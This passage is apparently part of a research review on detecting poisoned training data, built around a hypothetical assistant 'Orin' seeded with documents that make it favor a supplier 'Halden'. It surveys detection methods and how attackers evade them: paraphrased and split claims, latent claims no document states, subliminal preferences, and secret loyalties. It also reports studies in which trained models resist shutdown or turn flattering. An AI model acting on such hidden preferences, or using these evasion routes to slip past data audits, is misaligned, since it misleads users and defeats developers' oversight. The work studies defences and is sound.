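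In *Organize the Web*, Wettig, Lo and colleagues (2025) measured how closely clusters of web pages match the pages' topics and formats. They labelled a corpus of 200 billion tokens with 24 topics, such as health, and 24 formats, such as tutorials. Separately, they sorted the pages' embeddings into 24 clusters with k-means. Normalized mutual information, which is 0 for unrelated groupings and 1 for identical ones, was 0.46 between clusters and topics but only 0.13 between clusters and formats. Using 576 clusters changed these figures by at most 0.03, so finer clustering doesn't seem to capture format much better.

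Literary texts gave a similar result. *Embedding Style Beyond Topics* (Icard, Zve and colleagues, 2025) compared 73 of Raymond Queneau's retellings of one bus journey, each in a different style, with 73 of Félix Fénéon's news items, which share a style but cover many topics. The news items' embeddings were more spread out in 9 of 12 encoders in French and 11 of 12 in English. Style had a less regular effect. In English, with six encoders, Queneau's varied retellings were significantly closer together than versions a language model had rewritten in a single style.

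These results suggest that planted documents in different genres could still end up near one another if they shared a topic. But a text's source can matter a lot when sources differ sharply. In *The Medium Is Not the Message*, Fan, Sachan and colleagues (2025) clustered summaries of US congressional bills together with senators' tweets. Some clusters contained mostly bill summaries or mostly tweets, even though both discussed the same political issues. Language had an even stronger effect. When one encoder was given a German or Italian summary of a Swiss court decision, it ranked the summary of the same decision in the other language first only 17.5% of the time.

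Fan and colleagues trace this to how encoders are trained. An encoder learns to place related texts close together, but developers often draw each batch of training examples from a single source. The encoder is then rarely trained to match texts across sources, so texts from each source can end up in their own region of the space.

### Removing language and source from the embeddings

Fan and colleagues also tested a correction. They labeled each document with its source or language, found the directions in the embeddings that correlate with the label, and removed them while changing the embeddings as little as possible. On the German and Italian summaries, this raised the share of correct first matches from 17.5% to 82.6%. It didn't help with pairs of English news articles from dozens of outlets, many of which had only a few articles in the data. Planted web pages may be spread over many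 sites in the same way.

The labels may also be missing. Kiepura, Ash and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Label-Free Deconfounding of Document Embeddings Work?*, clustered the embeddings with k-means and used the clusters as labels instead. On Swiss court summaries in three languages, the share of searches that found a matching summary among the ten nearest documents rose from 49% to 97%, the same as with the true labels.

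The method works only if the clusters happen to match the unwanted attribute. Kiepura and colleagues also tested summaries of US Supreme Court cases from three sources.

| Encoder | No correction | Clusters used as labels | True labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| E5-small | 62.6% | 78.7% | 80.0% |
| MiniLM | 69.7% | 71.5% | 74.9% |

The clusters largely matched the sources with E5-small but hardly matched them with MiniLM. A developer without the true labels cannot reliably tell which case applies.

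For Orin, the attribute to remove would be the surrounding topic. Wettig and colleagues have released classifiers that could supply topic and format labels, but nobody seems to have tried this on planted documents. Kiepura and colleagues did not test genre or writing style. Using clusters as labels is also risky. If the developer has already narrowed the search to a set in which a fifth of the documents are planted, one cluster might be the poison. The correction would then remove the signal the developer needs.

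### Paraphrased documents

Jin and colleagues tested how wording affects CleanBase, which flags groups of documents with very similar embeddings. They used a language model to rewrite the planted documents so that they kept their meaning but differed from one another as much as possible. Averaged over six collections, the share that CleanBase missed rose from 5.7% to 20.3%. The miss rate rose from 9.6% to 41.4% on Natural Questions, but only from 0% to 0.8% on a small collection of scientific documents.

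Paraphrasing lowered the attack's average success rate only slightly when there was no defense, from 53% to 47%. With CleanBase in place, it raised the rate from 8% to 20%.

The choice of encoder mattered more than the paraphrasing. On the original Natural Questions attack, CleanBase missed 9.6% of the planted documents with one encoder, 41.6% with a second and 92.6% with a third. A developer would therefore have to test several encoders on known examples before relying on one. The documents about Orin could also vary much more in topic than these planted documents did.

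### Backdoors triggered by style or sentence structure

Some attacks on text classifiers use a writing style or sentence structure as the trigger. For example, an attacker rewrites sentences on many subjects in biblical English, and the model learns to respond to the style. Because the poisoned examples share a style, these attacks don't show how defenses cope with documents like the ones about Orin, which make the same claim in varied styles.

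The tests are better evidence about varied wording. CUBE, which clusters hidden states, handled it well in most cases. *Trigger-Invariant Contrastive Unlearning for Backdoor Removal* (2026) still uses CUBE to find poisoned examples, including those with a syntactic trigger, before repairing the model. The paper doesn't measure how many poisoned examples CUBE finds or how many clean ones it flags, so it adds little evidence about detection.

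*Detecting Stealthy Backdoor Samples based on Intra-class Distance for Large Language Models* (2025) clusters the responses in the training data instead of the inputs, because poisoned responses tend to show a clearer pattern. It reports better detection than earlier methods, including on syntactic triggers. The method requires the poisoned responses to resemble one another, as they did when Zhao and colleagues tested a biblical style. It also requires a response separate from the input, which a pretraining document about Orin doesn't have.

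A style trigger is also less dependable than a fixed phrase. *Defense Against Syntactic Textual Backdoor Attacks with Token Substitution* (2024) reports F1 scores above 80% on style-based poison wherever the attack worked. On movie reviews, the attack succeeded only 65.9% of the time, and the defense missed many poisoned examples. In *Rethink the Evaluation for Attack Strength of Backdoor Attacks* (2022), a style attack on hate-speech data had an effect of only about 1%, too small to count as a backdoor by the paper's standard. A likely reason, given in *Large Language Models Are Better Adversaries* (2023), is that a style trigger's strength depends on how far the style departs from the dataset's usual one.

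An attacker who uses an inconspicuous style as a trigger gets a weak trigger. The attacker behind the Orin documents avoids this problem because the style doesn't have to trigger anything, so each document can imitate the usual style of its genre.

### Orin's claims, split ten ways

Claim clustering should cope better with variation, because extraction discards most of the style and surrounding text. But extraction can miss some claims, and clustering can separate different wordings of the same claim. If extraction finds the claim in 60% of the 250 planted documents, close to the coverage of the weakest extractor that Metropolitansky and Larson tested, 150 copies remain. If these are split evenly among ten wordings and each wording is clustered separately, the result is ten clusters of 15.

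The same recall would reduce the 1,000 honest claims about Orin's preferences to 600. The planted claims still make up 20% of the total, but each cluster of 15 makes up only 2%. Under the k-means condition given earlier, a group at 20% must be about 2.0σ from the rest, and a group at 2% about 5.7σ. A cluster of 15 would also not stand out among honest clusters, and a developer who ignores clusters with fewer than 20 claims would miss all ten planted clusters.

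The developer doesn't have to find every cluster, though. If a reviewer has a 20% chance of noticing each one, the chance of noticing at least one of the ten is 89%, assuming the chances are independent. The developer can learn the name Halden from one suspicious cluster, then search for it and recover the planted documents that contain it, including those that extraction missed.

### Merging the clusters

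Loosening the merge threshold, the maximum distance at which two claims count as the same, could rejoin split clusters. But a threshold loose enough to reunite the 150 planted claims would also add honest claims to the cluster. If it added 300 honest claims about Orin's recommendations, only a third of the cluster would be planted, and its description would probably become too general to mention Halden.

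When Jin and colleagues varied CleanBase's similarity threshold, a stricter threshold missed more planted documents and a looser one flagged more clean ones. No threshold eliminates both errors, because a claim's embedding may lie closer to that of its contradiction than to that of a paraphrase.

A developer can also merge claims by entailment. One statement entails another if the second must be true whenever the first is. For example, "Orin always recommends Halden" entails "Orin sometimes recommends Halden", but the reverse doesn't hold. A language model can check pairs of claims and link each specific claim to the more general ones it entails. Specific claims that entail the same general claim may form a group. This method keeps contradictory claims separate even when their embeddings are similar.

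This also helps when claims differ in generality. "Orin recommends Halden to farmers" and "Orin recommends Halden to hospitals" don't entail each other, but both entail "Orin recommends Halden to some customers". If no document states that broader claim, a language model would have to generate it. The broader claim also can't be too general, because nearly every claim in the set, honest or planted, entails "Orin makes recommendations".

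Checking all 750 claims against one another in both directions would take about 560,000 comparisons. Using embeddings to shortlist the 20 nearest neighbors of each claim would cut this to 15,000. The shortlist can be long because the entailment check rejects neighbors that only share a claim's subject. It is unknown how well entailment linking works on planted documents. In tests by Giri and colleagues, one model gave high contradiction scores to unrelated text, which is a reason to check the comparisons by hand first.

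### Does variation weaken what the model learns?

Research on how models acquire facts suggests that varied wording usually helps them learn. If so, an attacker could vary the wording of planted documents to avoid detection without making them less effective.

In *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026) taught models with 4 and 8 billion parameters invented facts, such as that a metal called Zorvathine melts when cooled below −10 °C. Some models saw each fact repeated in two fixed formats, and others saw 24 varied examples, including rewordings, questions with answers, and consequences of the fact. They then asked the models new questions, such as whether a Zorvathine vessel would stay solid while holding liquid nitrogen. They graded each answer strictly, on whether it was right, and leniently, on whether it contained the relevant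 fact.

After training on repeated statements, lenient scores were 26 to 28 points higher than strict ones, and the models could often state the fact but not use it. Varied examples reduced the gap to 3 or 4 points. Training longer on the repeated statements did not consistently improve results on questions that required using the fact. The attacker wants Orin to act on a preference for Halden, not just recite it, so varied documents would probably work better than copies.

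Variation didn't make a planted fact last longer. O'Neill and colleagues taught a model one fact and then ten others. When they taught the later facts through repeated statements, the model correctly answered 9.0% of questions about the first fact if it had learned that fact by repetition, and 7.8% if it had learned it from varied examples. When they taught the later facts through varied examples, the figures were 47.8% and 44.2%, respectively. Retention depended on the later training data, which the attacker may not control.

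Moderate variety may be enough for a model to generalize from a planted fact. *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge* (2026) cites earlier work by Allen-Zhu and Li in which five rewordings of a fact were enough. The paper uses 200 to 300 short documents per invented entity in each language, about as many as were planted about Orin. They include blog posts, advertisements and forum replies, to imitate how facts appear on the web. Models share little of this knowledge across languages, so an attacker who spread 250 documents over ten languages might get the effect of only about 25 in each.

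Too much variety can slow learning. In *Facts in Stats*, Behnia, Deora and Thrampoulidis (2025) trained very small models on artificial sequences in which each of 100 facts appeared in one to nine of ten possible contexts. With more contexts, the models took longer to learn the facts but could eventually recall them in contexts where those facts had never appeared. With little training, a moderate number of contexts worked best. Pretraining may include each planted document only once or a few times, so an attacker with 250 documents could also do best with moderate variety, though results from such small models may not carry over to real ones.

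*AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) reports mixed results from rewriting factual documents in varied forms to improve a large model's knowledge. When the rewritten documents were mainly from encyclopedias and a knowledge base, longer training runs did not bring the expected gains. Extending the rewriting to a broader set of web documents raised one factual-question score by about 3 points in a short run.

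Variation can also broaden the trigger the model learns. In *ToxScreen* (2026), researchers trained a backdoor on several phrases for one concept, and the backdoor then responded to prominent US political figures in general. An attacker may therefore not need to plant every phrasing. The wider trigger also helps a defender who tests the finished model, because a test prompt can set off the behavior without matching any planted phrase.

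Vagueness seems to weaken an attack more than variety does. *Believe It or Not* (2025) examined which features of synthetic documents make a model believe a false fact. The researchers started with inconsistent, vague and obviously artificial documents and had a language model revise them in different ways. Making the documents more consistent with the false fact or more direct in stating it strengthened the belief substantially. Making them more realistic or their sources seem more credible mattered much less. An attacker can thus vary genre and wording freely, but documents that blur the claim to get past an extractor will probably also be less effective at making the model believe it.

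## What if no document states the claim?

An attacker may not need any document to state the claim, even vaguely. Suppose each of the 250 planted documents reports a single purchase. In one, a farm asked Orin for a pump and Orin suggested one from Halden. In another, a clinic asked about beds and Orin suggested Halden's. None of the documents mentions a preference, and honest customers post similar reports. "Orin favors Halden" is a latent claim, a proposition that a set of documents supports whether or not any of them states it. The claim-clustering pipeline would extract 250 accurate statements about pumps and beds, but not the claim that the developer needs to find.

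### Learning a city from its distances

In *Connecting the Dots* (2024), Treutlein and colleagues tested whether language models can learn a fact that no training document states. In one task, they gave five real cities invented names such as "City 50337". They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on about 5,000 statements per city, each giving the distance or direction between that city and a known one.

A statement that City 50337 is 16,900 km from Sydney only places it somewhere on a large circle. Two such circles usually cross at two points, and a third circle shows which point is right. The team left out known cities within 2,000 km so that no single statement would reveal the location.

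They then asked types of questions that weren't in the training data, without letting the model write out its reasoning first. The model correctly named the city that the invented name stood for (Paris, for City 50337) 56% of the time on average. It also gave the correct local food a probability of 57% when the wrong options came from neighboring countries, a task that required identifying the city's country.

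The other four tasks varied what the model had to work out:

| Task | What a training example showed | What the model had to infer | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coins | Flips of a named coin | How biased the coin is | Some ability to tell a 70% coin from an 80% one |
| Functions | One input and output of a named function | The formula | Correct definitions for most of the simple functions |
| Parity | Whether the sum of several hidden 0s and 1s is odd | Each hidden value | 80% average probability on the correct value |
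| Mixture of functions | Three inputs and outputs from one of two unnamed functions | Which two functions | Better than the baseline, but poor |

The coin task shows how many examples a model can combine. Telling a 70% coin from an 80% one with 90% confidence takes at least 122 flips, so no small group of training examples contains the answer. The models' answers were rarely certain, but models trained on the 80% coin consistently gave "80%" a higher probability. The team could use these probabilities alone to tell which coin a GPT-3.5 model had trained on in 22 of 24 cases.

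The last task is the only one where the examples share no name, and GPT-3.5 did poorly on it. An attacker who removes the shared name to defeat sorting by subject may therefore also make the claim harder to learn.

These models all trained on datasets that contained little besides the evidence. Pretraining would mix the evidence with much irrelevant text. Treutlein and colleagues expect that this could make the inference harder, although they add that more varied data could also help. They didn't look for the smallest number of examples that works, so it is unknown whether 250 would be enough. They judged that the models of the time were unlikely to make such inferences where it matters for safety. However, they tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which are much weaker than current models, and GPT-4 did better on all four tasks they gave both.

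### What later studies found

Models can also infer things about themselves. *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences* (2026) cites earlier work in which models fine-tuned on examples of insecure code later described their own code as insecure. The attacker wants a similar effect in Orin, with the model picking up a disposition from examples of behavior.

The evidence may also be split between different kinds of document. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) reports that models can interpret examples of behavior using facts stated in earlier training data. It also describes experiments in which models absorbed more from sources that the rest of the training data had shown to be reliable. An attacker could state a claim in some documents and use others, which never mention it, to make the source look reliable.

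*Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026) examined how models learn grammar. The researchers used hand-written rules to set aside every sentence that directly showed a grammatical pattern. They then used influence functions, which estimate how much each training example affects what a model does, to pick the 60,000 most influential of the remaining sentences. Retraining without those sentences lowered accuracy on the pattern more than retraining without a matched random set of sentences, for all 15 patterns and all five models tested.

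A defender can therefore find indirect evidence even when it is spread over tens of thousands of sentences. But the search starts from a behavior the defender already knows about, as it did when Reddy and colleagues traced harmful answers to training examples.

### Inferring across documents

To find a latent claim before training, an extractor has to consider many documents together. It can't try every combination, because a million documents form about 500 billion pairs, and inferring even the location of City 50337 takes at least three statements.

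Sorting by subject makes the problem much smaller. Suppose there are also 1,000 honest reports of Orin's recommendations, and a quarter of them name Halden because Orin chooses evenly among four suppliers. With the 250 planted reports added, Halden gets 500 of 1,250 recommendations, or 40%. If the true rate were 25%, we would expect about 312, with a standard deviation of about 15. An excess of 188 is far too large to be due to chance, though the cause could still be that Halden makes better products.

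The defender should sort the reports by subject, draw conclusions from each whole group, and only then cluster the conclusions. If the defender clusters the reports by meaning first, those about pumps and those about hospital beds will probably end up in separate clusters. Suppose this produces 50 clusters of 25 reports, with five planted reports in each cluster. Halden would then get 10 recommendations per cluster when about 6 are expected, an excess of only 1.7 standard deviations.

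At about 20 tokens each, the 1,250 statements would easily fit into one prompt, but a model given all of them may still fail to identify the pattern. Treutlein and colleagues put up to 200 of their training documents into GPT-3.5's prompt instead of training on them. The model did worse on every task than it did after training, and it essentially failed the locations, coins and parity tasks. The team didn't let the model reason in writing, though a defender could.

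*Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* (2026) suggests that reasoning helps. The models had to work out the layout behind a random walk from their prompts and then use it. Frontier reasoning models did better than open-weight models, especially when the layout was a simple line, and the task became easier when the prompt gave more guidance about the layout. Similarly, a defender would probably learn more by asking which companies Orin recommends, and how often, than by asking whether anything looks odd, but it is difficult to know which questions to ask.

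Nobody seems to have tested this approach on planted documents. It also depends on the evidence sharing a subject. Reports that say "the assistant" instead of "Orin" would fall outside the group, and some poison has no connection to the subject it affects.

### Poison with nothing to extract

Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) tested defenses against poison of this kind in *Phantom Transfer*. Their datasets contain short answers to ordinary instructions, such as to explain what an API is or convert a temperature. Models trained on them come to favor Catholicism, Ronald Reagan, Stalin or the United Kingdom, although the team had removed every answer that its filters flagged as referring to the favored subject.

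The table shows how often GPT-4.1 Mini named the subject when asked for its favorite religion, president, leader or country. Models trained on clean answers of the same kind never did. SPECTRE is the version of spectral signatures that uses robust statistics.

| Defense | Catholicism | Reagan | Stalin | UK |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66% | 76% | 65% | 46% |
| Random removal of 10% | 66% | 78% | 59% | 36% |
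| Spectral signatures | 72% | 78% | 65% | 36% |
| Activation clustering | 56% | 64% | 49% | 30% |
| SPECTRE | 56% | 82% | 57% | 36% |
| Language model looking for suspicious themes | 74% | 62% | 47% | 34% |
| Language model told how the attack works | 46% | 68% | 55% | 32% |
| Rewriting every answer | 32% | 24% | 22% | 52% |

Spectral signatures did no better than removing answers at random. After activation clustering, the rates were 6 to 14 points lower than after random removal, but the preference remained strong. Each figure comes from about 50 questions put to one trained model, so some of that difference may be chance.

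The language model that looked for suspicious themes read 1,000 samples, listed what seemed wrong with them, and then checked every sample against the list. It caught between 0.1% and 1.2% of the poisoned samples, although the same procedure flagged 7.8% of a clean dataset. Telling the model exactly how the attack worked and which subject it favored raised the share caught to between 1.4% and 5.8%. Both versions did much better on other datasets. The theme search caught every poisoned example in a dataset with an odd trigger word, and the informed version caught all of the poison in several datasets designed to look harmless.

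Draganov and colleagues also trained a classifier on real examples of the poison, which an ordinary defender would not have. It sorted samples into five groups, one for clean samples and one for each of the four subjects, with at most 40% accuracy, where guessing would score 20%. Filtering with it stopped the Stalin attack completely but left the other three at 34% to 56%. Any single answer seems to contain very little of whatever carries the preference.

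This is weaker evidence against clustering than it may seem, because the datasets in the table were entirely poisoned. There were no clean examples for a clustering method to separate from the poisoned ones, and any data left after filtering was still poisoned.

The team did build half-poisoned datasets for a version of the attack that uses a trigger. The informed language model and the rewriting failed to stop that version too, but the team reports no clustering results for it.

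The embeddings also came from a general-purpose sentence encoder that was never trained on the poison. The classic methods use activations from a model that was trained on it, and it is unknown whether the poison would stand out more in those.

If a whole dataset is poisoned, a defender needs something outside it to compare it with. Draganov and colleagues compared word frequencies in a poisoned dataset with those in a clean version of the same dataset. This caught only 4% to 5% of the poisoned examples and wrongly flagged a similar share of clean ones. They did not try the same comparison with a trained model's activations.

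Mixing in enough trusted data can also weaken the attack by diluting the poison, even if the defender can't tell which examples are poisoned. In a test on another model, Gemma 3, the strength of the preference depended on the share of the data that was poisoned, not on the number of poisoned examples. Souly and colleagues found the opposite for backdoors.

### Overt poison, read one transcript at a time

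Reading examples one by one works much better when the examples themselves are objectionable. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) trained models to encourage extreme acts in support of one politician, but only when a user already seemed inclined toward them. They mixed the poisoned conversations with ordinary ones and drew 100 transcripts at random from each mixture. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small language model, then rated each transcript from 1 to 5 for how concerning it was as training data. Its prompt did not mention politics or loyalty.

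| Poison in the mixture | Transcripts rated 5 | Of these, poisoned | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12.5% | 7 | 5 | 71% |
| 6.25% | 5 | 3 | 60% |
| 3.125% | 3 | 1 | 33% |

The model raised two false alarms in every row. Precision fell because there was less poison to find, and the model may not have become any worse at finding it. We would expect about 12, 6 and 3 of the 100 transcripts to be poisoned, so the model caught roughly a third to a half of them each time. These rates are only a rough guide because the numbers are so small. If they held for the million documents in the Orin corpus, the model would catch about 100 of the 250 planted ones and raise about 20,000 false alarms.

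That may be enough for a developer who only wants to know whether a dataset deserves a closer look. Lamerton and Roger argue that even one flagged sample could prompt an investigation. Questioning the finished models was less informative, because none of five standard techniques revealed the loyalty unless the questioner already knew which politician to ask about. But Lamerton and Roger also warn that subtler training data could evade this kind of dataset monitoring entirely, as the answers in *Phantom Transfer* nearly did.

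### Can a reader predict what a whole dataset will teach?

If no single example reveals the poison, a defender can try to judge the dataset as a whole. Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026) built 6,575 small datasets to study how well people and models can do this (*Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*). Each dataset has about 150 prompts with answers and makes a model trained on it more likely to show one of eight behaviors, such as resisting shutdown or writing like someone from the 19th century. Many look like ordinary post-training data. One contains everyday questions unrelated to distress, but a model trained on it responded to criticism with repetitive apologies.

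The team asked machine-learning researchers to read some of these datasets and pick which of the eight behaviors each one would produce. The 21 participants whose answers counted made 168 predictions, covering 64 datasets. They saw ten examples at first and could open the rest. Most datasets produce several of the behaviors, so in the main score a prediction is correct if it matches any of them.

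| Who guessed | Named any behavior the dataset produces | Named the intended behavior |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 50% | 12.5% |
| Researchers | 63% | 21% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 86% | 57% |

The 86% overstates what the model can do. When it missed the intended behavior, it usually answered "resisting shutdown", which 67% of these datasets happen to produce. Always giving that answer would have scored 67%, slightly better than the researchers. The 57% for the intended behavior is better evidence, since guessing would score 12.5%.

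A developer wouldn't have a list of eight options. In a version of the test without one, a different model read each dataset and named four possible side effects. For 19% of the collection, none of the four matched, which is a good result given that the team had selected the datasets partly because their effects were hard to predict. However, every dataset in both tests had a side effect, so the tests measure whether a reader can tell which behavior a dataset will produce, not whether it will produce any. A reader that also named four side effects for every harmless dataset would be of little use for detecting harmful ones.

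The datasets whose effects were hardest to predict also worked less reliably on other models. Ye and colleagues developed every dataset on one small model, then trained five other models on each. Datasets whose effects were correctly predicted by all three language models asked to do so worked on all five of the other models 84% of the time, compared with 53% for datasets whose effects none of the three predicted. Poison that is harder to recognize may therefore be more likely to fail on a model that the attacker couldn't test.

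A set of 150 examples fits in a single prompt, but a training corpus is too large, so the developer would have to divide it and have a model read one part at a time. The developer could sort the corpus by subject, which would keep the reports about Orin together. But this would scatter answers like those in *Phantom Transfer* across hundreds of subjects, with perhaps too few in each for the model to detect anything.

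### Simulating training with an average

Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *From Data to Behavior*, look for the effect in the model's hidden states instead of the text. Their method imitates training without changing the model's parameters:

1. Run the training examples through the untrained model and record the hidden state of each example's last token at every layer.
2. Average these vectors over the dataset, giving one vector h per layer.
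3. Ask the model test questions. While it answers, replace each hidden state a with a + αh, where α sets the strength.
4. Compare the answers with the model's usual ones.

If the examples share a faint association with pandas, averaging should keep it while the differences between examples partly cancel out. Adding the average back then pushes the model's answers in the same direction. These are the results for Qwen3-14B on four datasets that never mention the subject they promote:

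| Subject | Named before training | Predicted | Named after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pandas | 13.4% | 25.8% | 30.0% |
| United Kingdom | 5.4% | 13.0% | 11.2% |
| Ronald Reagan | 9.4% | 22.0% | 98.4% |
| New York City | 75.8% | 83.0% | 3.4% |

The method's predictions were close for pandas and the UK. For Reagan, it predicted the right direction but missed most of the effect. For New York, it predicted a rise, but training caused a sharp drop. A keyword search found nothing in any of the four datasets, and neither did GPT-4o when asked to judge the text.

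Wang and colleagues tried values of α from 0 to 8 and reported the best result. Too large an α makes the model produce nonsense, and it is unclear how a defender who hasn't trained the model would choose the value. They also counted shifts below a threshold as no change, and the threshold differed between models and tasks, so the false-alarm rate on new data is hard to judge.

The method took about a fifth to a quarter as long as fine-tuning on Qwen3-14B, and about a tenth as long on a Gemma model. Four examples were enough to show that the preference for Reagan would rise, partly because every example in the dataset was poisoned. The team leaves mixtures of poisoned and ordinary data to future work.

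Dilution is likely to be a serious problem, because poison moves the average of a set by only ε times the distance between the poisoned and clean means. In the full Orin corpus, that is 1/4,000 of the shift a wholly poisoned set would produce. Raising α doesn't help, because it magnifies the clean part of the average just as much. Among the claims about Orin's preferences, ε is 20%, so the shift would be a fifth of its full size. This method therefore also works better after sorting by subject.

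### Comparing two sets feature by feature

A defender who has a second dataset for comparison can look for differences between the two. Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, do this for preference data, which pairs a better response with a worse one to teach a model to respond more like the better one. They use a sparse autoencoder, the kind of network that Jiang and colleagues used to turn activations into labelled features. They then test whether each feature differs between the preferred and rejected responses by more than chance would explain. The features that pass this test are things the model might learn, including some that nobody intended.

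The team applied this method to Dolci, a widely used public dataset. They found signs that it teaches flattery and weakens a model's safeguards, and a model trained on it did become easier to talk into answering harmful requests. The team did not need to suspect these effects in advance or find a single response that showed them clearly.

Bhalla and colleagues also poisoned 5% of the prompts in Dolci's training data to teach traits such as overconfidence or excessive formality. That experiment tested how well a developer can suppress a known trait, not whether the feature comparison would discover it. Most of their methods greatly reduced the traits, but deleting the tokens that expressed a trait was less reliable when the trait was spread thinly through the text.

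A statistical test can benefit from more data than fits in a reader's prompt, but rare poison is still hard to detect. Pretraining text has no rejected responses to compare against, so the developer would need a clean corpus of similar text. Suppose a feature appears in 1% of ordinary documents and in all 250 planted ones. In a corpus of a million documents, the planted ones would raise its count from about 10,000 to 10,250. The difference in the feature's count between two clean corpora of that size has a standard deviation of about 140, so this increase is only 1.8 standard deviations. If the autoencoder had 65,000 independent features, more than 2,000 harmless ones would rise by at least as much by chance.

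Among the 1,250 claims about Orin's preferences, the same feature would appear in 21% instead of 1%, and the test would easily detect the difference. This assumes the autoencoder has a feature that responds to all the planted claims. A feature for recommending products would not help, because it would appear just as often in the honest claims, and the autoencoder may not have a feature for Halden.
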